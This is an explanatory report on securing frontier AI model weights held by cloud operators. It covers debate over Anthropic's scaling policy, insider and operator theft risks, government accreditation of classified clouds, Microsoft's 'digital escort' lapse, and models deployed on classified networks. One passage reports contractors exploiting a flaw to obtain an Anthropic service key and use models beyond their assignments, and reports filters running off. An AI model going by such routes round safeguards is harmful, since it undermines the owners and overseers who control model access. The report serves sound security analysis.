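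The policy also said that Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy, and would try to clarify the text in the next update. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification. Anthropic could therefore adopt his reading without breaking its rules, but few outsiders would have guessed that reading from the policy.

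### How likely an operator is to steal

Whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft would steal a customer's model weights is a separate question from whether Anthropic kept its word. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the following year. If the three are independent and equally likely to do so, that is about 2% each. These are one person's guesses, and the 6% refers to attempts, not successful thefts.

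Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. He worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups getting hold of a dangerous model, and did not think theft by a large cloud company added much to that risk.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that the executives responsible would probably go to prison. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing the weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of being caught, the theft would be profitable on average if the penalty were less than 30% of that value.

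This calculation treats the company as the decision-maker, but its executives would personally risk prison and receive only a small part of the gain. Habryka replied that executives do sometimes commit crimes under pressure, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That case makes theft by an operator conceivable but gives little basis for estimating how likely it is.

The year covered by Habryka's estimate ended in November 2026 without any publicly known attempt of this kind. This is weak evidence against his estimate, since he thought an attempt unlikely and a successful one might have stayed secret. His estimate also leaves out theft by an operator's employee acting alone or by an outsider who breaks into the operator's systems. Both seem more likely than a theft ordered by the board, and operators design their technical safeguards mainly to prevent them.

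### Amazon's Nitro System and the NCC Group review

One of Habryka's critics in the discussion cited Amazon's Nitro System as an example of such safeguards. Nitro moves networking, storage and management from the server's main processor to separate Amazon-designed cards, and leaves a very small hypervisor on the server. Administrators have no general login to the host and maintain it through a limited set of commands, each of which requires authorisation and is logged. Amazon calls this "zero operator access" and says it applies even to its most senior staff.

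The security company NCC Group reviewed these claims for Amazon and published its report in 2023. It examined whether employees could log in to the host or install unapproved software, and whether any administrative command could reach customers' data. It found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". The review is useful outside evidence about what employees could do through software, though Amazon hired the reviewer.

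NCC Group reviewed the system's architecture but did not try to take data from a running server by attaching equipment to it, and the claims it assessed do not cover that kind of attack. Its review therefore does not contradict Habryka, who expected a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware to be able to extract the weights, for example by reading them from the memory bus. He accepted that nobody could simply walk up to a server and read the weights.

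The review of Nitro also does not cover theft by Amazon itself, which signs all the software that Nitro accepts, though several people would probably have to cooperate. The critic presented Amazon as typical of any competent cloud company, but the review is not evidence about Google's or Microsoft's systems. An owner with three operators needs a comparable review of each, recent enough to cover the machines that now run its models.

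### When assurances have failed

A 2023 breach at Microsoft shows how an outsider can get past a large operator's defences without physical access to its servers. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys, a secret used to issue the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key dated from 2016 and was meant for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organisations' email too. The hackers read mail at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments.

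The State Department used detailed activity logs to detect the intrusion before Microsoft did. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that the breach had been preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had suggested that the key leaked through a file saved after a software crash, but later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key.

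The hackers took emails, and copying a terabyte of weights would probably have been easier to notice. They appear to have been the kind of targeted state attacker that ASL-3 excludes, so a similar theft of Claude's weights would not have broken Anthropic's promise. Even so, one stolen secret exposed many customers at once, including customers who had made no mistake, although Microsoft held the usual security certifications. A forged administrator's login might likewise give thieves control of a key-management service in the operator's cloud, which is another reason for the owner of the weights to keep that service elsewhere.

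This case gives some support to Habryka's worry about Microsoft, but a single case cannot show that Amazon or Google is safer. The board investigated Microsoft's breach in unusual depth, and comparable failures elsewhere may have received less attention.

An AI company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 report described its filters against weapons-related requests as consistent across environments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later safety report corrected an earlier one after the company found that contractors' conversations had run without those filters. On the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

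That route stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of the problem, which it then contained within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic had failed to apply a standard safeguard on one set of platforms, and a company can make the same kind of mistake about controls at its partners' data centres, which it has fewer ways to check. The incident is not evidence that an operator's staff could steal weights.

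### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It no longer makes a unilateral promise to reach the stronger security it thinks later models will need.

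Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states. If Anthropic could not show that it had the required safeguards, it would restrict deployment and further training. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally, but it still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

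It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Karnofsky also said he now better understood how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. The rewrite therefore changed Anthropic's promises about future models more than its current protection of weights already on commercial clouds.

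The new policy does not list the attackers it covers or require Anthropic to document security in partners' environments. Anthropic now describes its protections in risk reports published every three to six months, and it must keep its practices in line with each report or disclose noteworthy changes. Outsiders get a more regular account than before, but the policy requires a full external review only for the most capable models, and only when the public version of the report omits important information.

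The February 2026 report kept the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, and still did not state whether they could include an operator's staff, but it gave a different reason for the exclusion. In May 2025 Anthropic had argued that the threat did not warrant protection against such people. Now it wrote that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The second reason is more candid and less reassuring to an owner's customers, because Anthropic is conceding that the protection is missing, whether or not anyone needs it.

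Anthropic recommends that the industry secure models that can automate AI research against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies within such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google hosts Claude and also builds competing models. If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic would no longer need to guard against the theft that Habryka described to meet the recommendation.

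A theft of weights may now be more serious. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Claude Fable 5, which is on general release, has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable differs in having broader filters to block dangerous requests. Those filters run alongside the model, so someone who stole Fable's weights from an operator would have the restricted model without its filters.

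Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists targets for improving its safeguards. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres. It said these mattered more as it built its own data centres and rented more bare-metal servers, which are physical machines supplied without the operator's hypervisor. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of security improvements by July 2027.

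In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security rules and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. But it had put most of its effort into measuring how much the rules slowed its work, and had not focused on matching physical controls. Those are the controls most relevant to Habryka's argument when weights are in an operator's building.

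The roadmap's targets are not binding. Anthropic calls them public goals and grades itself on them, and it moved one deadline from May to September 2026 to prioritize other security work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company retains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since it now promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That criticism is somewhat too broad for security, because Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it fits the levels above ASL-3 better.

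A separate framework, required by California's SB 53, may bind Anthropic more firmly than its voluntary policy. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. Breaking a promise in it could bring a fine, whereas breaking the voluntary policy would mainly embarrass the company.

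### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the operators themselves

Other leading developers have published less about hosting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and lists weight security among their shared elements. The policies it compares include the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from 2025.

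OpenAI's framework lists general types of control for its more dangerous models, such as restricted access, supply-chain security and independent audits. Google DeepMind's recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for several kinds of misuse up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. A RAND level is easier to check than a general list. Neither framework appears to have an equivalent of Anthropic's 2025 clause on partners' environments, or to state whether a host's employees count as insiders.

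The omission matters less for Google DeepMind, because its parent company runs the data centres that serve most of its models. It matters more for OpenAI now than in 2023, when the company said it shared its weights only with Microsoft. Habryka's question to Anthropic also applies to each operator OpenAI adds, but OpenAI has made no promise as specific as Anthropic's for a critic to test.

METR's comparison also includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but as developers of their own models. Their promises to protect the weights of a customer such as Anthropic are in cloud contracts and technical documents like those for Nitro, not in their safety policies. The contracts that cover frontier models are mostly private.

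## How governments accredit clouds and data centres for classified data

For more than a decade, governments have kept classified data on machines that private companies own and run, so they have had to decide when to trust an operator. They do this through accreditation, in which a system or building is assessed and an official then formally approves it to handle data of a given sensitivity. The United States publishes many of its rules for clouds that hold Secret data.

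American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how badly its disclosure would damage national security. Some intelligence also counts as sensitive compartmented information, which even people with a Top Secret clearance may see only if they are approved for the relevant compartment.

### From a list of controls to Impact Levels

Most of the American rules draw on one catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. It lists more than a thousand security measures, called controls, from encrypting stored files to screening employees. An organisation starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm, and then adjusts it. In August 2025 NIST added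 three entries, in a release mainly about developing and updating software, and left the baselines unchanged.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies the catalogue to cloud services, so that agencies can share one assessment instead of each repeating it. Its strictest baseline, FedRAMP High, is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm. FedRAMP's 2026 rules rename this baseline Class D and call the programme's approval a "certification", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP chose this term to distinguish its approval from an agency's own decision to use a service.

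FedRAMP does not cover classified data, so systems that hold it follow CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the government's Committee on National Security Systems. Officials rate each system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then select further controls from the NIST catalogue to match. They can also add overlays, extra sets of controls for particular kinds of data, such as classified information.

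The Defense Department combines all this into Impact Levels. The main public reference is the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025). The department tightened its rules on foreign staff in September 2025.

| Impact Level | Data | Who may share the hardware | Operator's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity data | Any customer | Anyone, including foreign citizens |
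| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including some that supports military operations | Other customers, with strong virtual separation | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | Federal government customers | Same as level 4 |
| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | Federal government customers, in a dedicated Secret cloud | US citizens with background investigations |

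A service at Impact Level 6 (IL6) must meet FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the overlay for classified information and some further controls that the Defense Department adds. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a tool that adapts IL6 for AI developers, each of these overrides the ones before it where they conflict, so the department's additions take precedence.

### One Secret region, from contract to monitoring

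Before a military command can process Secret data in a cloud region, a group of data centres managed together, the operator needs a sponsor within the Defense Department and a facility clearance. A facility clearance is a decision that the company and its premises may hold classified material, and the government grants one only when a contract calls for classified work. DISA notes that an operator without cleared premises from earlier contracts therefore cannot get IL6 authorisation before it wins a contract.

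The command first categorises its data. Secret data needs IL6, with high ratings for confidentiality and integrity, and the command negotiates any special availability needs in the contract. A companion volume, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), covers the command's own duties, also only for data up to Secret.

The next step is to select the controls and decide who is responsible for each. If the command rents virtual machines, the operator is responsible for the buildings, hardware and hypervisor, and the command is responsible for the operating systems and programs it installs. If the command buys a finished application, the operator or application company is responsible for nearly everything, though the command still manages its users' accounts.

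An outside assessment company then tests the controls and writes a report. For a region in the operator's own data centres, DISA checks this report together with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles the facility clearances. If the region is inside a military data centre, the department's own assessors do the work.

Two officials must approve a cloud service before a command can use it. DISA's authorising official first signs a provisional authorisation, confirming that the service is good enough to host data at a given level. This covers only that service, and the software needed to operate or configure it needs separate approval. An official in the command's own chain then signs an authorisation to operate, accepting the risk to the command's data.

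Once the region is running, the operator scans it for vulnerabilities every month and undergoes a yearly assessment. It must give 30 days' notice of significant changes and six months' notice of a possible change of ownership. DISA can revoke the authorisation, but it calls that "an extreme measure" and would first work with the operator to fix the problem. A large operator with many military customers may therefore be hard to remove in practice.

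An AI company can itself be a supplier in this system. DISA gives the example of company A, which runs its application on company B's cloud in company C's data centre. The guide applies to all three. Company A needs its own authorisation, inherits B's security strengths and weaknesses, and may lose its authorisation if B loses its own. An AI company in A's position would be harmed by its operator's security failings and also accountable to the government for them.

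### Top Secret systems

DISA's rules cover data only up to Secret, and the intelligence agencies set their own for systems that hold sensitive compartmented information. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and now titled *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*. The current version replaced one from 2015. The 2008 original let the agencies adopt standards from NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems, according to Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503*, so the rules for Top Secret and Secret data largely grew out of the same standards.

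Under ICD 503, an authorising official decides whether to approve a system outright, approve it with conditions or refuse it. This official must be a government employee and must record the reasons for the decision. Someone else must do the security assessment. The head of the agency remains ultimately responsible for the risk, so the agency cannot pass that responsibility to its cloud company.

ICD 503 also directs agencies to accept one another's assessments wherever practical, including assessments of cloud services, without repeating the tests. They should still test any differences in how they configure the service. ODNI acknowledges that when systems are connected in this way, a risk accepted by one agency "is effectively accepted by all". A model owner with several custodians is in much the same position, since a weak decision in one place can expose what the others hold. An agency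 must notify the intelligence community's chief information officer when it accepts a high remaining risk in a system whose breach would do severe harm.

Accepting another agency's authorisation of a cloud does not give anyone access to the data in it. An agency can agree that the cloud is secure and still refuse to share its files with the other agencies that use it.

### Buildings, cables and guarded crossings

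An operator must keep IL6 equipment in a facility approved for classified processing, on infrastructure used for nothing else. In ordinary colocation, a company may not know who is renting the next rack. DISA also requires IL6 clouds to run in a closed environment, with their management systems as isolated as the systems that store and process the data. This matters for model weights because the management systems are one way to reach them.

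Sensitive compartmented information needs a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), built to a directive called ICD 705. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that borrows from the directive, lists the directive's main subjects as perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing and protection against stray signals. The technical specifications normally require bars in a ventilation duct that passes through the perimeter if its opening is larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of A4 paper.

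TEMPEST is the government's name for the study of stray signals and the defences against them, which include radio shielding and filters on power lines. Horvath and colleagues recorded such signals from a gaming GPU, so the concern applies to accelerators too. Shielding helps to contain these signals, which confidential computing does not address. Builders also separate "red" areas, where people or machines may handle secrets, from "black" areas, which have no network path to the red ones.

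Data also needs protection when it leaves the building. Over short distances, it can travel through a protected distribution system, a cable route hardened or guarded against tapping. Longer links need encryption approved by the National Security Agency (NSA). Customers reach an IL6 cloud through the Defense Department's Secret network, SIPRNet, or another approved circuit. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the NSA's "Rule of Two", under which two devices from different suppliers encrypt the data in sequence.

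Using two suppliers reduces the risk here, although it increased the risk in the custodian calculation. If each encryption device has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw, an eavesdropper who must break both devices has a 0.04% chance of finding flaws in both. If two custodians each held a full copy of the weights behind a different device, a thief would need only one flaw, and the chance of finding one would be about 4%.

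Classified networks also need new software and data from outside, and sometimes have to send results back. They use cross-domain systems, which inspect each file and pass only approved types, or data diodes, which physically allow traffic in one direction only. Weights brought in through a diode could not be sent back out through it, but a person could still carry them out on a disk, which is why the rules focus so heavily on staff.

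### Staff and owners

At IL6, every employee of the operator with access to the systems must be a US citizen with at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance. Employees whose mistakes or misconduct could affect the whole government need the deeper investigation normally used for Top Secret. Cleaners and maintenance workers need an investigation or an escort, and top corporate managers need clearances. DISA also requires the operator to have at least five employees with the deeper investigation, so that they can take part in higher-level meetings with the government.

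Clearance makes employees eligible for access, but they also need a reason to see particular data. DISA states that operators' staff usually have no such reason but could still gain access through their duties. Anthropic's "sophisticated insider" poses the same problem. The government responds by vetting staff, limiting their access and recording what they do.

For the most sensitive tasks, officials can add a two-person rule, so that nobody can act alone. This control is listed in the NIST catalogue as dual authorisation, and American rules require two people to be present when anyone handles Top Secret encryption keys. If each of two employees independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to steal in a given year, the chance that both were willing would be one in 100 million. The real chance must be higher, because one colleague can recruit or deceive another.

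The government also examines who owns the operator. A company under foreign ownership, control or influence cannot get a facility clearance until it reduces that influence to the government's satisfaction. This can mean a board resolution, outside directors with security duties, or a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens run the business and the foreign owner gives up most of its control. An AI company can ask a cloud operator for contractual promises about its ownership, but it has no comparable power to reorganise the operator's board.

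All data must also stay in facilities under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States. This removes most of the worry about competing governments that Richardson and colleagues describe for data centres abroad, and leaves the US government with an undisputed claim.

### Encryption keys and confidential computing

For stored data, the Defense Department applies the same principle as Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that the operator should not have the key. At every Impact Level, a customer's system must be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that the department alone controls. The customer can keep the keys on its own network, rent a dedicated hardware device for them, or use an operator's key service that the NSA has evaluated.

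Such an evaluation takes at least three months. NSA staff prefer to test the service directly but accept the company's own statements where they can't. DISA claims only that customer-controlled keys limit the threat from operators' staff by "increasing the work necessary" to reach unencrypted data.

The customer can also erase data without the operator's help by destroying the only key to it, which makes every encrypted copy on the operator's disks unreadable. The same method would work for stored weights.

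DISA has no comparable requirement for data in use. In its sections on encryption and key management, it tells operators to keep an unencrypted key in memory no longer than necessary, but does not ask for trusted execution environments or attestation. These technologies could help operators meet broader controls in the NIST catalogue, such as one for separating programs with hardware. Operators can therefore use confidential computing in a classified cloud but do not need it for accreditation, whereas RAND's SL4 benchmark is stricter on this point.

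The difference comes from whether each side trusts the operator. Confidential computing is designed to protect data even if the operator is dishonest, at least against attacks through software. The government instead investigates the operator, clears its employees and controls the room, and then allows the machines to handle readable data. The laboratory attacks on memory partly support the government's caution about physical access, since an attacker would have to carry an interposer past the guards and open a server without a colleague noticing.

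Accredited facilities and TEEs are each still useful when the other is in place. A cleared administrator could copy readable weights from an ordinary server, but would get only encrypted data from a TEE. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their TEE threat models, and accredited facilities are designed to deal with those attacks.

### Several companies under common rules

The US government contracts with several cloud operators for classified work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. The Central Intelligence Agency had picked the same four companies and IBM for its own cloud contract two years earlier.

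| Company | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS Secret Region | AWS Top Secret regions |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret | Azure Government Top Secret |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud, in a version cut off from outside networks | Same product |
| Oracle | Isolated government regions | Isolated government regions |

Several of these companies also host or build frontier models, and some of those models now run on classified networks. The Defense Department keeps a wider catalogue of cloud services on its DoD Cyber Exchange website, which lists each service's Impact Level and status. The catalogue can include services that are not approved for use, and has included a Databricks service at IL5 with the note "Not Authorized for Operational Use".

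The arrangement shows that several competing companies can hold a government's secrets under one set of rules, but not that using more companies adds no risk. The government spreads different data across its operators, so a breach at one need not expose what the others hold. A model owner gives every operator the same weights, which could all be stolen from any one of them.

The accredited clouds are also less separate from the commercial ones than they appear. DISA expects an IL6 service to be "an exact or close copy" of the company's commercial offering, so a flaw in the commercial hypervisor may exist in the Secret region too. An attacker would still have to reach the isolated network to exploit it, but a copy of the weights held there carries some of the shared risk q in the custodian calculation.

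### Britain's move away from certificates

Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. As in the United States, companies that hold Secret or Top Secret material on their own premises need a facility clearance. Suppliers of cloud services for Official information describe how they meet 14 principles published by the National Cyber Security Centre, and each public body decides whether the evidence is good enough for its purpose.

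The contrast is larger in defence, where the Ministry of Defence began in 2023 to replace accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design. The senior official responsible for a project must manage its security risks from the first design until the system goes out of use, and show evidence along the way. The project no longer works towards a certificate from a separate accreditor.

This makes it harder for a project team to treat security as a form to complete before launch. But it removes an independent person who could refuse to sign, and the official who remains has deadlines and a budget to meet. The British approach would also give a model owner less external assurance, because there may be no common certificate to inspect.

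Intelligence agencies can depend on foreign operators under either system. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Britain's spy agencies had agreed to use Amazon's cloud for Top Secret material, with the data held in Britain. ICD 503 requires American agencies to accept the authorisations that their "Five Eyes" partners (Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) give their own systems, when those systems hold American intelligence at an equivalent level.

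### Microsoft's digital escorts

Practice can drift far from these rules. In July 2025 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*). The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", American citizens with security clearances, who typed in the commands for them, according to MeriTalk.

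The escorts were meant to stop espionage and sabotage, but many knew much less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. An engineer who helped develop the arrangement told ProPublica that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea".

Microsoft had designed the arrangement, which lasted nearly a decade, to get around the requirement that people handling sensitive data be US citizens or permanent residents. That requirement applies at Impact Levels 4 and 5, whereas Impact Level 6 excludes even permanent residents. This suggests that the systems held sensitive but unclassified data, although DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* refers to classified systems.

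Microsoft said it had disclosed the programme to the government, but senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about it. ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025 and found that it mentioned neither the company's operations in China nor foreign engineers. Both accounts could be partly true if Microsoft told some officials about escorts in general but left out where the engineers were. Either way, the people who authorised the service did not know that engineers in China helped maintain it.

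Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July, soon after the story became public. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica. He also ordered an outside audit.

In September the department changed its security guide. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its clouds, escorts must understand the technology they supervise, and operators must log each command along with the identity and country of the people involved, ProPublica reported. The new rule is looser than Hegseth's earlier written statement that foreign engineers from any country should never have access.

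A law signed in December 2025 went further for people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, barring them from direct or indirect access. It also required a briefing to Congress by June 2026 and annually for the next three years. When the law passed, the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about the progress of its inquiries. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers stole or damaged anything.

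Model weights face much the same risk, because an escort who can't read a script could run one that copies a model's files to the wrong place. If a model owner had asked its operator only whether everyone with access had a clearance, the operator would have truthfully said yes.

### What accreditation would give a model owner

An AI company cannot rent a Secret region to protect the model it sells to the public. IL6 clouds serve federal agencies and contractors doing Secret work for them, and only companies under contract to the government may provide one. The AI company can instead copy the rules for these clouds, or serve government customers within those rules.

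Accreditation is evidence that a system is secure but doesn't prove it, even when the system holds the government's own data. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High service although its reviewers had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft had tried for years, without success, to explain fully how it protected data moving between its servers. GCC High holds sensitive government data but is not one of the classified clouds, which undergo additional checks.

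The same investigation points to a conflict of interest, since cloud companies hire and pay the outside firms that assess them. IL6 assessments use such firms too. DISA and the counterintelligence agency check the firms' reports, which should help, but they start from documents that the operator and its assessor prepared. They can therefore miss what those documents leave out, as the escort case shows.

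People with security clearances also steal classified data. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst working in a SCIF in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents onto rewritable CDs. A terabyte of model weights would fill about 1,400 such discs but would fit on one portable drive, so the size of the file does little to prevent theft unless the facility blocks or controls removable storage.

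The largest gap for a model owner is that the official who signs the accreditation accepts the risk to the agency's data and mission, and has no duty to consider how a leak would harm the AI company. An agency might reasonably accept a 2% chance of losing a model that it could replace with a competitor's, while the owner would consider the same risk far too high.

The rules on keys could work against the owner of the weights, because they would give the government exclusive control of the keys if the agency treats the weights as part of its own system. DISA also states that the department owns the data its users place in a cloud unless the contract provides otherwise. A licence would presumably let the owner keep ownership of the weights, but an owner would be wise to have the contract cover both ownership and keys before anyone loads the model.

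Remote key release becomes harder too. A key service on the owner's premises cannot send keys to a server on an isolated Secret network, so the owner would need a second key service inside that network, with cleared staff to run it. If the agency or the operator ran it instead, the owner could no longer refuse a key request. The owner might not see the logs either, because they could be classified.

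Hosting a model in a classified cloud also adds a custodian without making the existing ones safer. If four commercial custodians each carry a 1% risk, the owner's total risk is 3.9%. Adding a classified copy with a risk of only 0.1% would raise the total to 4.0%, and nearly all of it would still come from the commercial copies.

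## AI models deployed on classified networks: the record so far

An owner that puts its model on a classified network has to rely on the government's rules to protect the weights there. Since 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, have all accepted this, and Google sells a version of its cloud for running models on classified networks. Companies and officials have published enough to show who supplied most of these models and who ran them, but very little about how the weights reached the networks or who could copy them there.

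| Deployment | Weights from | Machines run by | Classification | How the weights got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | OpenAI | Microsoft | Top Secret | Not public |
| Claude (2024) | Anthropic | Amazon, with Palantir's software | Secret (IL6) | Anthropic gave each model to the Pentagon or a contractor; the method is not public |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Classified, level not public | In locked briefcases |
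| Gemini (2025) | Google | Google, a contractor or the customer | Up to Top Secret | Not public |
| ChatGPT and Grok in the Maven system (2026) | OpenAI and xAI | Not public | Classified, level not public | Not public |

### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

In May 2024 Microsoft made GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies in an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. Fortune (2024) reported that William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, confirmed the deployment. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa to run the model. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. Microsoft already held OpenAI's weights, so the deployment added a new site without adding an operator.

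Chappell described the model as static, so it could read secret files but not learn from them. He wanted to stop it from revealing secrets later. A static model also suits the owner of the weights. If GPT-4 had learned from Top Secret files, the government might have treated the changed weights as Top Secret too, and OpenAI could have lost access to a version of its own model.

Fortune reported that the service went live before the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it. Accreditation exists to protect the agencies' data, so a model's owner can't assume it will be finished before the weights arrive. Microsoft does not appear to have explained how it moved the weights into the isolated cloud, how it installs newer models there, or whether OpenAI can inspect the machines.

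### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic reached classified networks through Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts. In November 2024 the three companies announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment on Amazon's cloud. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic designed for national security users.

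More is known about this deployment than about the others because Anthropic later sued the government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying heavily on a statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He has a stake in the case, but the government offered no evidence against his technical description.

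Anthropic provides each model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors and takes no further part in deploying it. The cloud company and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so to update one it must train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

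Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore has no technical means to enforce its contractual rules on use.

The Pentagon has good reason to want this arrangement, but it leaves the model's owner unable to detect a theft. If an administrator copied Claude's weights, Anthropic would depend on Amazon, Palantir or the Pentagon to notice and tell it. The public record shows who tested the models, but not who could read the weights, whether the machines used confidential computing, or who held the decryption keys.

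### o3 on the Venado supercomputer

The transfer to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is the only one with a public account of how the weights travelled. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). That May, OpenAI brought the weights of o3 to the site in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, 2026).

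Venado was not yet on a classified network when the briefcases arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory described the move to one as a future step when it announced the partnership, and scientists first used the model for general research. By 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had reported that o3 was running on the classified network. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so Venado may have been isolated before it joined the classified network.

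Carrying the weights by hand avoided the need for a network connection between OpenAI and the laboratory. If OpenAI encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, a thief who seized the briefcases would have gained nothing, but neither side has disclosed whether OpenAI did this. Each update delivered this way needs another trip. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has since replaced o3 with a newer model.

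The operator here is a contractor, Triad National Security, rather than a cloud company. Triad manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's Impact Levels do not apply. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Triad does not sell a competing AI model, so it lacks the motive in Habryka's argument about Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Foreign spies are still a risk because they have good reason to be interested in Los Alamos.

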